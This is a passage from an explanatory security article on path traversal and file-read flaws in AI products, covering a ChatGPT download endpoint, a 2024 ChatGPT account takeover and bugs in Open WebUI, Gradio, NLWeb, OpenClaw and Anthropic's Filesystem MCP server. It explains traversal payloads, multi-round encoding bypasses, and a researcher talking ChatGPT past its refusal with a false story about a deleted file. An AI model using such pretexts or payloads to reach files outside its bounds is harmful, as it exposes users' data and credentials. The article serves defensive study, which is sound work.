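# Path traversal and local file inclusion in LLM tools and code-execution systems

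## What are path traversal and local file inclusion, and where do AI products handle files?

Path traversal is a software flaw that lets input make a program use a file outside the directory its developers meant it to stay in. Local file inclusion (LFI), a related flaw, strictly means making an application load or execute a file already on its server, though people also use the term for any flaw that returns such a file. The American non-profit MITRE has included path traversal since 2006 in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. The entry, *CWE-22*, now lists AI and machine learning as a technology in which the flaw is often prevalent.

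A chatbot that only exchanges text rarely needs a file name. But products built on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, now take uploads, run code, return spreadsheets and charts, and edit files on users' own computers. In each case, a program receives a file name and opens the file, and the security risk depends heavily on which program it is and where it runs.

### How a name becomes a file

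The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes how the kernel, the core of the operating system, follows a path such as `/srv/charts/march.png`. If the path starts with a slash, it is absolute, and the kernel starts at the root directory of the process (the running program) that asked for the file. Otherwise the path is relative, and the kernel starts in that process's working directory. It then looks up each name in the path in turn, using the directory it has reached so far. Two names, called dot segments, have the same meaning everywhere: `.` is the directory the kernel has reached, and `..` is its parent. There is nothing above the root, so `/..` is the same as `/`.

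A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another location, and programs follow it by default. When the kernel reaches one partway along a path, it continues from the link's target, following up to 40 links per path. A path can therefore leave a directory without containing `..`.

The kernel then decides whether to open the file by checking the file's permission bits against the account the process runs under, regardless of who sent the web request. A process running as root, the administrator account, bypasses nearly all of these checks.

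An operating system can give a process its own root directory or a private view of the whole file system. Containers, the isolated environments in which many AI products run code, rely on this, so `/etc/passwd` inside a container and `/etc/passwd` on the host machine are normally two different files.

Suppose a small web service keeps charts in `/srv/charts`, its base directory, and returns one by name:

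```python
BASE = "/srv/charts"

def send_chart(name):
    return open(BASE + "/" + name, "rb").read()
```

A request for `march.png` opens `/srv/charts/march.png`. A request for `../../etc/hostname` makes the program open `/srv/charts/../../etc/hostname`. Each `..` moves up one directory, so the path leads from `/srv/charts` up to the root and then down to `/etc/hostname`, the file that holds the machine's name. The kernel has resolved the path correctly, but the developer intended names to refer only to charts and never wrote code to enforce that. An attacker who doesn't know how deep the base directory is can add extra `..` components, because any that would go above the root have no effect.

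MITRE calls this relative path traversal. In absolute path traversal, the attacker supplies a full path, such as `/etc/hostname`. The program above happens to block this, because it concatenates the strings into `/srv/charts//etc/hostname`, which doesn't exist. With Python's standard function for joining paths, the absolute path would replace the base directory. If the charts folder contained a symbolic link called `latest` that pointed to `/etc`, the harmless-looking path `latest/hostname` would also lead to `/etc/hostname`.

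The standard defence is to canonicalise a path before checking it. Canonicalisation resolves dot segments and links to find the one real location the path names. A containment check then tests whether that location is inside the allowed directory.

### What people mean by "LFI"

CWE-22 defines path traversal by where the accessed file is located. A program that reads, overwrites or deletes a file outside its permitted directory has the same flaw in each case, although the consequences differ greatly.

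In the strict sense, file inclusion means getting an application to execute code from a file. It has its own MITRE entry, *CWE-98*, which is specific to the web language PHP. PHP's `include` statement loads a file and runs any PHP code in it, so a visitor who can influence the file name can choose what runs. The file can be one already on the server. For example, an attacker can get PHP code into a file the server routinely writes, such as its access log, and then have the application include that file. MITRE gives "local file inclusion" as a term for this.

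Arbitrary file read is an outcome in which an attacker can obtain any file that the vulnerable process has permission to read. Traversal is a common way to achieve this, but not the only one. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to the tool connections of AI products, also lists tools that can access a whole home directory or file system when they need only one folder. An attacker doesn't need traversal with such a tool because it has no meaningful boundary to escape.

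Advisories often confuse path traversal with local file inclusion. GCVE's *CWE-22*, a page in a public vulnerability database, holds two records that both use the words "Local File Inclusion" for different flaws. In Kurmi Provisioning Suite, administrators could display any file the application's account could read, including configuration files with the database password. In JetTabs, a WordPress plugin, a logged-in contributor could make the server execute PHP from a file of their choosing. An October 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* is classified as file inclusion (CWE-98), but the harm it describes is disclosure. The two flaws can overlap because PHP executes only the code between its own tags and prints the rest, so including a plain configuration file displays it.

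Advisories for AI products mostly describe path traversal in the CWE-22 sense. *CVE-2026-65700* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, is typical in form. Its title is a CVE number, the public identifier of a disclosed flaw. The flaw is in h2oGPT, an open-source chat program that used the caller's login token as a folder name in a path without checking it. INCIBE classifies the flaw as CWE-22 and says it allows reading, writing and deleting any file the server process can reach. It is rated critical, the top band of CVSS, which scores severity from 0 to 10. VulDB's *Submit #771967*, a report on the agent program Agent Zero, uses the wording "Arbitrary File Read via Path Traversal", which is about as exact as these advisories get. GCVE's *CWE-22* listing also includes a September 2026 flaw in an AI file-analysis tool.

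In the handful of records examined here, AI advisories that mention "LFI" usually use the term loosely. One of MITRE's examples is a text-generation interface whose developers tried to prevent "Local File Inclusion via path traversal" but forgot to account for the Windows backslash, which let an attacker delete files. "Path traversal" is the better name for the flaw in these products, and "arbitrary file read" is the better name for what an attacker often gets out of it.

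### The parts of a product that runs code

A language model by itself produces text. To analyse a spreadsheet, it needs somewhere to run programs. It also needs somewhere to put intermediate files, as *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) points out in describing OpenAI's design. A sandbox, an isolated environment in which code written or chosen by a model runs, provides both.

The user types into a chat interface, in a browser or an app. The interface connects to a backend, the vendor's servers, which pass messages between the user, the model and the sandbox. A file store may keep uploads and results for longer than the sandbox exists. The download endpoint is the web address on the backend that returns a generated or uploaded file to the user.

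In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, Sean Park of Trend Micro inferred how ChatGPT's sandbox handled files, mostly from tests in 2024. He found that the sandbox was a Linux container with two main programs, a web server that communicated with OpenAI's backend and a Jupyter kernel, which is a process that executes Python. Files were stored in `/mnt/data` by default, and the web server, not the Python process, moved them in and out. OpenAI has since extended the container. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that the model could also run shell commands and had a tool that downloads a file from a given web address to a given path.

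Many products also reach files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a language model, and a client inside the user's application sends the model's calls to it. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) distinguishes local servers, which run on the same machine as that application, from remote ones. A local server may be a small program on somebody's laptop. *MCPGuard* (2025) notes that MCP servers typically pass model-generated parameters straight to the underlying tool, so classic web application flaws apply to them.

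Prompt injection occurs when material a model reads contains text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes an attack in which such text leads the model to choose a tool and fill in valid arguments that contain the attacker's input. The tool call then delivers that input to a server the attacker may have no other way to contact.

AI products also store credentials, the passwords, keys and session cookies they use to access other systems. When Willison had ChatGPT explore its own container, the environment variables (settings that a process inherits when it starts) included a user name and password for OpenAI's internal package proxy. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent product, has a cloud browser that saves the cookies of logged-in sessions but not the passwords, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*.

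### One chart, from request to download link

Say a user uploads `sales.csv` and asks for a chart of monthly revenue. In a product laid out the way Park describes, the chart takes this route:

1. **Upload.** The browser sends the file to the backend, and the backend forwards it to the web server in the sandbox. That web server opens a file in `/mnt/data` and writes the contents. If the product keeps the original file name, part of this path comes from the user.

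2. **Code.** The model receives the request and the file's location, and writes a short Python program that reads `/mnt/data/sales.csv` and saves `/mnt/data/revenue.png`. The backend sends the program to the sandbox's web server, which passes it to the Python process. The model chose these paths, and the Python process opens both files.

3. **Link.** The model's answer mentions the chart, and the product has to turn that mention into something a browser can fetch. In OpenAI's interface for developers, as OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* guide explains, the answer carries an annotation with a container ID, a file ID and a file name. A developer can then replace the model's file link with one that points to the developer's own site, an approach that a forum thread, *Retrieve OpenAI LLM Generated Documents Using Responses API*, describes. No process needs to open the chart at this step, but a name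 that began in the sandbox may now be part of a web address.

4. **Click.** The browser calls the download endpoint with a path or an ID. The backend passes the request to the sandbox, where the web server opens the chart and sends back its contents. The user can edit anything the browser sends.

Different processes create the chart in step 2 and open it in step 4, and they may have different rights. Park found that the user's code ran under a restricted account named `sandbox`, while only root could enter the web server's folder. These folder permissions suggest that the web server ran with wider rights than the user's code. If it did, a download request might return files that the user's code could not read.

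The contents of the link also matter. If the browser sends only an ID, the backend looks up the file's location in its own records, and the visitor has no path to tamper with. But in a case that a researcher disclosed in 2026, the download request in ChatGPT's consumer version contained the sandbox path along with the conversation and message IDs, according to Rankiteo's incident summary, *OpenAI*.

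Other products handle the chart differently. OpenAI's containers expire after 20 minutes without use and lose their data, so OpenAI tells developers to keep copies on their own systems. When a developer does that, a process outside the sandbox opens the file. Agent Zero's download endpoint accepted a path and opened the file at that path directly. If the user says "save the chart in my project folder", the model may put a path into an MCP tool call. The client forwards the call to a local MCP server, which opens the file on the user's computer.

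### Whose file system, and what else is in reach?

The same traversal string can be nearly useless to an attacker in one of these places and very useful in another, depending first on whose file system the path resolves in.

The ChatGPT flaw reached only files in the sandbox, according to InternetUA's *У ChatGPT знайшли лазівку до службових файлів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that calls it both LFI and path traversal and says OpenAI has fixed it. Park remarks that the code and data in such a sandbox are not usually an attacker's main target, because they hold nothing sensitive. The user's own uploads are an exception. A local MCP server can expose more sensitive files. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the process running Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git typically has access to the developer's files and credentials. A confirmation prompt does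 not solve this problem. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that a user can approve a tool call in the client and the server can then open files with no confinement.

The harm also depends on what else that process can reach. A process with no network connection and no secrets can expose its files and little else. If it holds a key to another system, a file read may expose the key. If it can send requests, server-side request forgery (SSRF) is also a risk, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. This is dangerous because a machine inside a company's network can often contact services that outsiders cannot.

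The internet access available to code running in ChatGPT has varied by product and over time. In January 2026, Willison found that the container could not make general outbound requests but could install packages through an internal proxy. By the end of August, according to a summary of his later tests on news.baeke.info (2026), package installation seemed to have stopped working in ordinary chats, while ChatGPT Work ran code with real internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) also reported an unintended route from ChatGPT's supposedly isolated runtime to the public internet, through which a single malicious prompt could send out a user's messages and uploaded files.

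## How did ChatGPT's download endpoint come to return a system file?

In early July 2026, security news sites reported that a researcher known as zer0dac had made ChatGPT's download endpoint return `/etc/passwd`, a system file found on nearly every Linux machine. OpenAI had already fixed the flaw by then. zer0dac published the technical analysis on Medium, according to ETtoday's *ChatGPT文件下載機制出現漏洞* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

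The other accounts are second- or third-hand. Rankiteo's *ChatGPT File Download Flow Vulnerability Could Be Abused to Access System Files* (2026), the most detailed of them, condenses an article from Cyber Security News. Rankiteo's *ChatGPT Guardrail Bypass Vulnerability Exposes LFI Risk Through Download Flow* condenses one from GBHackers, and InternetUA relies on Cyber Press. They agree on the main steps, but all seem to be based on zer0dac's own account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

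### From an upload to `/etc/passwd`

zer0dac began by uploading a dummy HTML file, which ChatGPT placed in the sandbox at `/mnt/data/test.html`. A direct request for a download link failed. ChatGPT treated uploads as temporary and, as ETtoday describes it, would usually tell users that they couldn't get the original back.

zer0dac then asked ChatGPT to edit the file, claimed to have deleted it by accident, and asked for a new link. This time ChatGPT issued one, and it worked.

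In the request behind the link, the web address identified the conversation, and a parameter called `sandbox_path`, which zer0dac was free to edit, held the file's location inside the sandbox. The obvious thing to try there is a run of dot segments followed by `etc/passwd`. According to Rankiteo, zer0dac instead kept the valid path and put the dot segments after it:

```
/mnt/data/test.html/../../../../etc/passwd
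```

Rankiteo's GBHackers summary and InternetUA both report that the endpoint returned the sandbox's `/etc/passwd`. ETtoday reports only that an attacker could try to reach content outside the permitted area.

On a modern Linux system, `/etc/passwd` lists the machine's accounts with their ID numbers and home directories but, despite its name, holds no passwords. Any account can normally read it. Researchers often use it to prove that they can read files because it is always in the same place, is easy to recognise and reveals very little.

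### Why the reported path should have failed

On an ordinary Linux system, this path leads nowhere, because the kernel requires every name before the last to lead to a directory. But a program can also shorten a path as text, by deleting each `..` together with the name before it, without ever looking at the disk. The two methods give different results as soon as they reach the first `..`:

| Component | Collapsing the path as text | The Linux kernel |
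|---|---|---|
| `mnt` | `/mnt` | enters the directory |
| `data` | `/mnt/data` | enters the directory |
| `test.html` | `/mnt/data/test.html` | finds an ordinary file |
| `..` | `/mnt/data` | stops with an error |
| `..` | `/mnt` | |
| `..` | `/` | |
| `..` | `/` (no effect) | |
| `etc` | `/etc` | |
| `passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | |

An ordinary file has no entries inside it, not even `..`, so the kernel returns "Not a directory" and opens nothing. Collapsing the path as text treats files and directories alike, so the first `..` cancels `test.html`, the next two cancel `data` and `mnt`, and the fourth has nothing left to cancel.

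Python can do either. Take the chart service from the previous section, with a real chart called `march.png`:

```python
import os

p = "/srv/charts/march.png/../../../etc/hostname"

open(p)              # fails: march.png is not a directory
os.path.normpath(p)  # gives "/etc/hostname"
```

So if the endpoint did return the file, some program probably collapsed the path as text before the kernel opened it. This is an inference from the reported path, and OpenAI has not published the code that would confirm or refute it. It fits Rankiteo's explanation, which attributes the flaw to inconsistent path normalisation (a common name for collapsing paths in this way). Alternatively, `test.html` could have been a directory by the time of the request, but nothing in the accounts suggests that.

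The path that zer0dac sent also hints at how the check worked. The server may have tested only whether the text began with `/mnt/data/`, before a later step resolved the `../` segments and opened the result. That test would reject a bare `../../../../etc/passwd` but accept zer0dac's path, which would then resolve to `/etc/passwd` with no further check. The server may instead have looked for the name of a known upload at the start of the path. Either way, the check and the file operation would have used different versions of the same path.

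It's harder to say where the collapse took place. The browser probably didn't do it, at least if `sandbox_path` came after the question mark in the web address, as parameters usually do. Browsers remove dot segments only from the part before the question mark.

That leaves OpenAI's backend and the web server that Park found inside the sandbox. If the backend copied the path into the address of its own request to that server, the networking library could have collapsed it on the way. RFC 3986, the internet standard for the syntax of web addresses, defines a purely textual procedure for removing dot segments. In that case the bug could exist without any OpenAI engineer writing code to collapse paths. The sandbox's web server could equally have called something like `normpath`.

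### Which control was missing?

The less important of the two failures was that zer0dac could get ChatGPT to issue the link through prompting, though much of the coverage focused on how this was done. The articles call it a guardrail bypass, where a guardrail is a restriction on what a model will do.

The server could have prevented the leak by resolving the path and rejecting anything outside `/mnt/data`. Even if ChatGPT had still produced a download link in response to the story about the deleted file, zer0dac would have got back only their own upload. Changing ChatGPT's response to the story would not have fixed the endpoint, because anyone who got a download link some other way could still have edited `sandbox_path`.

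OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended the model's refusals as a security measure. In a comment on *Jailbreaking GPT-4's Code Interpreter*, a post about an early version of the feature, someone who had helped build the feature wrote of the sandbox's boundaries, "They're not inside the Python interpreter, and they're not in the model." The commenter added that many of the refusals people had taken for security measures were unwanted behaviour. The comment is much older than zer0dac's report and doesn't discuss the download endpoint, but it is good evidence against treating a ChatGPT refusal as a security control that someone had bypassed.

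The pretext was probably also unnecessary. ChatGPT was reluctant to return uploads, but it routinely gives users files it has made. A user who asked for a chart would have received a download link, and the request behind that link would presumably have had the same `sandbox_path` parameter. The backend may have required the IDs of a real conversation and message, but an ordinary chart request would have supplied those too. If this is right, persuading the model led zer0dac to the endpoint but had little to do with why it was vulnerable.

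ETtoday's headline misleadingly attributes the attack to prompt injection, but zer0dac was the user and typed the messages openly. The difference affects who could be harmed, because an attacker who plants instructions in a document can act inside someone else's session. zer0dac was working in their own session, and Park says each ChatGPT conversation triggers the launch of a container, so the exposed file system most likely belonged to a container that OpenAI had started for zer0dac.

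### What did the read expose?

Very little, as far as anyone has reported. Rankiteo and InternetUA both put that down to the sandbox.

ChatGPT's code tool had long let users browse that file system. *Prompt Injecting Your Way to Shell*, published by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI models, describes typing `list files /` and getting a listing of the sandbox's root directory. Since any account can normally read `/etc/passwd`, a user could probably have obtained it by asking ChatGPT to run a line of Python. OpenAI's bug bounty rules, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, put code execution inside the sandbox out of scope as an intended feature, so it's debatable whether a read confined to the sandbox counts as a flaw.

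The folder permissions that Park found suggest that the endpoint might have been able to open files that the user's code could not, which would have given the user additional access. Fetching `/etc/passwd` is a poor test of this because every user on the system can read that file. Trying to fetch a file that only root can open would have settled the question, but none of the reports mentions such an attempt.

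zer0dac did warn that bugs like this often serve as the first step in a longer attack, for example one that goes on to read environment variables, according to InternetUA. That's a reasonable general point. No account describes zer0dac taking such a second step in ChatGPT.

### The fix and the dates

InternetUA reports that OpenAI confirmed the problem and rewrote the download mechanism to block both the pretext and the traversal. According to ETtoday, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT generates download addresses so that they no longer reveal internal paths. Rankiteo's GBHackers summary adds that OpenAI strengthened its file path validation. OpenAI published no technical details.

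Better validation would be more useful than hiding the path, because it would stop the traversal even if the path stayed visible. Hiding the path makes the endpoint harder to discover, but anyone who remembered the old format could still exploit it if the server accepted a path without checking it properly. OpenAI could also have replaced the path with a file ID, as in its developer API. ETtoday's description is compatible with that but doesn't establish it.

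The accounts disagree on the dates. Rankiteo dates the incident to July 2026 in one summary and to January 2025 in the other. ThreatCluster's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Allows Access to System Files via Download Mechanism* (2026), an AI-written digest, dates zer0dac's discovery of the flaw to 2 July 2026 and OpenAI's patch to 3 July. Those look like the publication dates of the two news articles that the digest draws on. Judging by Rankiteo's summary, the 2 July article seems to have already reported the fix, which would rule out a patch the following day. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early July 2026, but the accounts don't establish when zer0dac found it or how long it had been there.

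Rankiteo's severity ratings are no more reliable. It scores the incident 25 in one summary, with the label "Attack without any consequences", and 60 in the other, with a label about leaks of employee data that its own text doesn't support.

### The 2024 account takeover

In *ChatGPT Account Takeover* (2024), security researcher Harel described an earlier and far more dangerous flaw in ChatGPT, which also arose because two components interpreted the same path differently. That path was part of a web address rather than the location of a file on a disk.

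Many websites use a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers that store copies of pages and deliver them without requesting them from the website again. ChatGPT used Cloudflare's. Storing copies is fine for pages that look the same to everyone. In web cache deception, an attacker gets the CDN to store a private page as if it were public, then retrieves the copy.

Harel's attack worked like this:

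1. **Finding the caching rule.** ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a public link. Harel noticed that these pages did not update when the conversation continued, and the response headers showed that Cloudflare was serving stored copies. CDNs often decide what to store by the file ending, such as `.css`, but these addresses had none. Harel worked out that the rule covered everything under `/share/`.

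2. **Building the link.** Harel wrote an address that began with `/share/`, then used a dot segment to climb back out, and ended at the address where ChatGPT returned the logged-in user's session data. This data included an access token, the string that proves to the server who is making a request. Harel wrote the slashes around the two dots in their encoded form, `%2F`. A browser would have collapsed a plain `/../` before sending the request, but it leaves `%2F..%2F` as it is.

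3. **Getting a victim to open it.** Cloudflare did not decode the slashes, so it treated the address as a page under `/share/` and passed the request on. OpenAI's web server did decode them. It resolved the dot segment and returned the victim's session data, which Cloudflare then stored as a shared page.

4. **Collecting the copy.** The attacker requested the same address, and Cloudflare handed over the stored response with the victim's token in it.

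An attacker with that token could take over the account, including its conversations and billing information. The victim only had to be logged in and click a link. OpenAI paid Harel a $6,500 bounty.

zer0dac's flaw probably worked in much the same way as the 2024 one. In the 2024 case, Cloudflare made its decision from the start of the path, but OpenAI's web server acted on the location the path resolved to. With zer0dac's request, a check probably accepted the path because it began with `/mnt/data/`, and a later step opened `/etc/passwd`. The 2024 flaw was much more harmful because Harel's link exposed another person's working credential, while zer0dac reached a nearly worthless file in a sandbox.

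It isn't obvious which component was at fault in the 2024 case. Under RFC 3986, an encoded slash is not equivalent to a plain one, so Cloudflare's interpretation was arguably more correct, though this didn't protect the victim. Storing pages under `/share/` was a sensible rule, and many web servers decode an address before deciding which page to return. A tester who examined either component alone could easily have found nothing wrong.

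## Why do checks on file paths fail?

In the ChatGPT case, the server probably checked one version of a path and opened another. Other AI products with similar problems usually had a check too, but it skipped a step, ran too early or compared the wrong things.

A sound check has five steps in a fixed order. Here is the chart service from earlier with all of them in place:

```python
import os
from urllib.parse import unquote

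BASE = os.path.realpath("/srv/charts")

def send_chart(raw):
    name = unquote(raw)                           # 1. decode
    path = os.path.join(BASE, name)               # 2. join to the base directory
    real = os.path.realpath(path)                 # 3. resolve dot segments and links
    if os.path.commonpath([BASE, real]) != BASE:  # 4. compare
        raise PermissionError("outside " + BASE)
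    return open(real, "rb").read()                # 5. open the resolved path
```

Web addresses can carry a character as a percent sign and a two-digit code, so `%2f` is a slash and `%2e` is a dot. A program has to decode these before it checks a path, or the path it checks may differ from the one it opens. Many web frameworks decode the address before the developer's code runs, in which case the program shouldn't decode it again.

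Step 3 canonicalises the path, and step 4 checks that the result is inside the base directory. Python's `commonpath` returns the deepest directory that two paths share, which is the base directory only if the file is inside it. Step 5 opens the resolved path, not the name in the request.

A correct comparison in step 4 catches many mistakes made in step 2, because it rejects any path that has ended up in the wrong place. It doesn't protect against a path that another program decodes again afterwards, or one whose links were never resolved.

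### Filters for `..` and the decoding problem

The obvious defence against path traversal is to look for `..` in the input and either delete it or reject the request. Deleting it in a single pass can create a new one:

```python
"....//etc".replace("../", "")   # gives "../etc"
```

Rejecting any request that contains `..` is safer but still leaves gaps. An absolute path such as `/etc/hostname` contains no `..`, and neither does a path that leaves the directory through a symbolic link. On Windows a backslash also separates directories, which the developers in MITRE's example forgot. A filter can also be too strict and reject a valid file name such as `results..final.csv`.

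Encoding causes the most persistent trouble. For example, Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface for language models, has a feature that forwards users' requests to a separate terminal server. The first version forwarded the path without checking it, so a user could send encoded dot segments through. The developers added a filter, but a second researcher got past it by encoding the dots twice, according to GitLab's advisory on the flaw. The percent sign is itself encoded as `%25`, so `%252e` becomes `%2e` after one round of decoding and a dot only after the second.

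The next fix, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50589* reproduces in part, decoded the path in a loop, which the code's documentation wrongly described as running until the text stopped changing. The loop stopped after eight rounds, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59221* (2026). If an attacker encoded a path nine times, one layer of encoding remained, so the check that followed found no `..` in it. Open WebUI forwarded the path, and the terminal server received the traversal in decoded form. The person who reported this used AI to help inspect the code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3597* (2026).

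OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had a similar flaw in the check that decides which web addresses need a login. *GHSA-V865-P3GQ-HW6M* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes how OpenClaw's developers raised the limit on decoding rounds from 3 to 32 and made the check "fail-closed", so that it refuses any path it can't fully decode. The second change matters more, because an attacker could get past a limit of 32 alone by encoding the path 33 times.

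Open WebUI could also have avoided counting rounds of decoding by re-encoding the checked path before forwarding it. Decoding it once at the other end would then have restored exactly the text that Open WebUI had checked.

### Joining a path that replaces the base directory

Gradio is a Python library for building web interfaces to machine learning models. Its FileExplorer component lets visitors pick a file from a directory that the developer sets as `root_dir`. The browser sends the selection as a list of path segments, and the `preprocess()` method joins them to `root_dir`.

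As mentioned earlier, Python's joining function lets an absolute path replace the base directory:

```python
os.path.join("/srv/charts", "march.png")      # "/srv/charts/march.png"
os.path.join("/srv/charts", "/etc/hostname")  # "/etc/hostname"
```

VulnCheck's *Gradio < 6.16.0 Path Traversal via FileExplorer.preprocess()* (2026) explains that in CVE-2026-49119, a visitor could remove `root_dir` from the resulting path by altering the list to include an absolute path. Dot segments also worked, so `FileExplorer.preprocess()` evidently had no containment check.

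According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-49119* (2026), an AI-generated analysis, Gradio's method for listing a directory's contents already used a helper function to reject unsafe paths, but `preprocess()`, in the same component, didn't use it until the fix. A visitor can bypass the page and send `preprocess()` a path that was never listed. The developers may have assumed it would receive only listed files, because the browser shows only those.

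A check can stop working even when its own code hasn't changed, as a separate Gradio flaw from early 2026 shows. On Windows, a path such as `/windows/win.ini` has no drive letter and starts at the root of the current drive. Gradio rejected such paths because Python classified them as absolute, but Python stopped doing so in version 3.13, as OSV's *GHSA-39mp-8hj3-5c49* (2026) reports. Python's path-joining function still discards the base directory when given such a path. On Windows machines running Python 3.13 or later, a visitor could therefore read arbitrary files without logging in, even if the developer had set up a login.

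### Normalising without comparing

In May 2025, Microsoft announced NLWeb, an open-source framework for giving websites a natural-language interface that AI agents can also use. Within weeks, the researchers Aonan Guan and Lei Wang found a path traversal flaw in the part of the server that returns static files, such as images and style sheets.

The code stripped any leading slash from the requested path, passed the rest to Python's `normpath`, and stored the result in a variable called `safe_path`, according to Neowin's *Researcher exposes Microsoft's flawed code that lets attackers access files* (2025). It then joined `safe_path` to a root directory and opened the file. The variable's name suggests that the developer expected `normpath` to remove dot segments. It does remove most of them, but it can't remove those at the start of a relative path:

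```python
os.path.normpath("site/css/../index.html")  # "site/index.html"
os.path.normpath("/../../etc/hostname")     # "/etc/hostname"
os.path.normpath("../../etc/hostname")      # "../../etc/hostname"
```

Python resolves every `..` in the first two paths. The third path is relative and its starting directory isn't specified, so Python keeps the leading `..` segments. NLWeb stripped the leading slash before normalising, so its paths were always like the third. Normalising the path before stripping the slash would have removed the leading `..` segments.

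Guan ran a copy of the server locally and requested a path with encoded slashes. The server returned `/etc/passwd`, and a second request returned the project's `.env` file. Guan didn't need to log in to get the `.env` file, which was much more useful than `/etc/passwd` because developers store settings and secrets in `.env` files, including the keys their programs use to call paid language models. iTnews' *Serious path traversal bug found in Microsoft's NLWeb "Agentic Web" tool* reports Guan's warning that stolen keys could lead to large bills.

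Microsoft's fix makes the server reject paths containing `..`, serve only files with one of 13 extensions, and resolve the full path to confirm that it lies inside an approved root directory. Neowin rightly calls the last check the most important. The extension list would have stopped both of Guan's requests, because neither `/etc/passwd` nor `.env` has a permitted extension. But it allows `.json` and `.txt`, and many programs keep credentials in JSON files.

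The list of allowed root directories was also too broad. It originally included the home directory of the account running the server, so a request could presumably fetch files from there without using `..`. A containment check can't block access to a directory that the list allows. If Microsoft left the home directory on the list, only the extension rule would protect the files in it.

Guan reported the flaw on 28 May 2025. Neowin dates Microsoft's patch to 30 May, but iTnews and ITPro's *Microsoft patched a critical vulnerability in its NLWeb AI search tool* (2025) both date it to 30 June, which is probably right. Microsoft told Guan on 1 July that it would not issue a CVE. Security scanners commonly match installed software against lists of CVEs, so this decision made it harder for people who had already deployed NLWeb to learn that they needed to update. Guan had to identify the safe version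 by the hash of a single commit in the public repository.

### `/data/cache_backup` is not inside `/data/cache`

Developers who compare the path with the allowed directory can still do so incorrectly. The most common mistake in the AI products covered here is checking whether the path string starts with the directory's name.

Open WebUI had this flaw in the endpoint that serves files from its cache (CVE-2026-54014). Suppose the cache is in `/data/cache` and an administrator has put a copy of some old data next to it, in `/data/cache_backup`. A logged-in user asks for `../cache_backup/users.db`:

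```python
path = os.path.abspath("/data/cache/../cache_backup/users.db")
# "/data/cache_backup/users.db"

path.startswith("/data/cache")     # True, so the server sends the file
path.startswith("/data/cache/")    # False, so the server refuses
```

The server correctly works out where the path leads, but then checks only that it starts with `/data/cache`. It therefore accepts a file from a neighbouring directory whose path starts with `/data/cache_`. The suggested fix was to add a slash to the end of the prefix, so that the neighbouring path would fail the check.

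OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2736* (2026) describes three requests that the flaw's reporter sent to version 0.9.5. The server returned a legitimate cache file and a file from a neighbouring directory, but refused `/etc/passwd` because its path doesn't begin with the cache directory's path. An attacker could therefore reach only directories whose names start with `cache`. The reporter also had to send raw requests, so that no browser or programming library would collapse the `..` in them before sending them.

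Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server had the same flaw, with more at stake. It lets an AI application such as Claude Desktop read and edit files, but only in directories the user has specified. In *EscapeRoute*, Beber gave it access to `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, then asked Claude to list `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. The server accepted the path and would have let Claude write there too (CVE-2025-53110).

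Embrace The Red's blog post *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes an independent discovery of the flaw with a more ordinary example. A user who shared `/mnt/finance/data` also shared `/mnt/finance/data-archived` without knowing it. People often name archives and backups by adding a suffix to the original name, so this could have happened without an attacker.

Beber reported the problem on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on 1 July. Beber also found a prefix flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is supposed to stay inside the directory where the user started it (CVE-2025-54794). According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an attacker had to find or create a directory whose name began with the working directory's name. The attacker also had to get untrusted text into what the model was reading.

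The bug in a `startswith` check is easy to miss because the check gives the right answer for every file inside the directory and nearly every file outside it. Most developers would test it with `/etc/passwd` and see it work.

### Checking the link and not its target

Even a perfect text comparison fails if part of the path is a symbolic link that the program hasn't resolved.

In text-generation-webui, a program for running language models locally, users can upload a picture for a chat character. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62364* (2025) reports that an attacker could upload a symbolic link instead, and the program would follow it and serve the contents of whatever file it pointed to. The entry calls this Local File Inclusion, using the term loosely. It doesn't explain how the link survives the upload, even though a browser normally sends a file's contents rather than the link itself.

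Two of OpenClaw's functions would read or write only files with approved names, such as `AGENTS.md`, inside the agent's workspace. But a file with an approved name could be a link to a file elsewhere, and OpenClaw would follow it. Averlon's *GHSA-fgvx-58p6-gjwc* gives the flaw a score of 9.3 because it allowed reading and writing any file on the host machine that OpenClaw's process had permission to access. The fixed version resolves each link and rejects only those that lead outside the workspace.

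The second Filesystem MCP server flaw (CVE-2025-53109) is the most instructive of these, because the server did resolve links and did notice when one led outside. This Python version keeps the logic of the original and leaves out the details:

```python
def validate(path):
    if not path.startswith(ALLOWED):
        raise AccessDenied
    try:
        real = os.path.realpath(path, strict=True)
        if not real.startswith(ALLOWED):
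            raise AccessDenied            # correct, but see below
        return real
    except Exception:                     # meant for files that don't exist yet
        parent = os.path.realpath(os.path.dirname(path))
        if not parent.startswith(ALLOWED):
            raise AccessDenied
        return path
```

The `except` block is meant to handle new files. When a user asks the model to create a file, the file does not exist yet, so resolving its path produces an error, and the server checks the directory that will contain it instead. But the block catches every error, including the "access denied" error that the server itself has just raised.

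Beber created a link called `test` that pointed to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that controls who may act as administrator. When the server received the path to `test`, it went through these steps:

1. It compared the text of the path with the allowed directory and accepted it.
2. It resolved the link, found `/etc/sudoers` and raised "access denied".
3. The error-handling block caught that error and treated `test` as a file that did not exist yet.
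4. It checked the directory that held the link, which passed.
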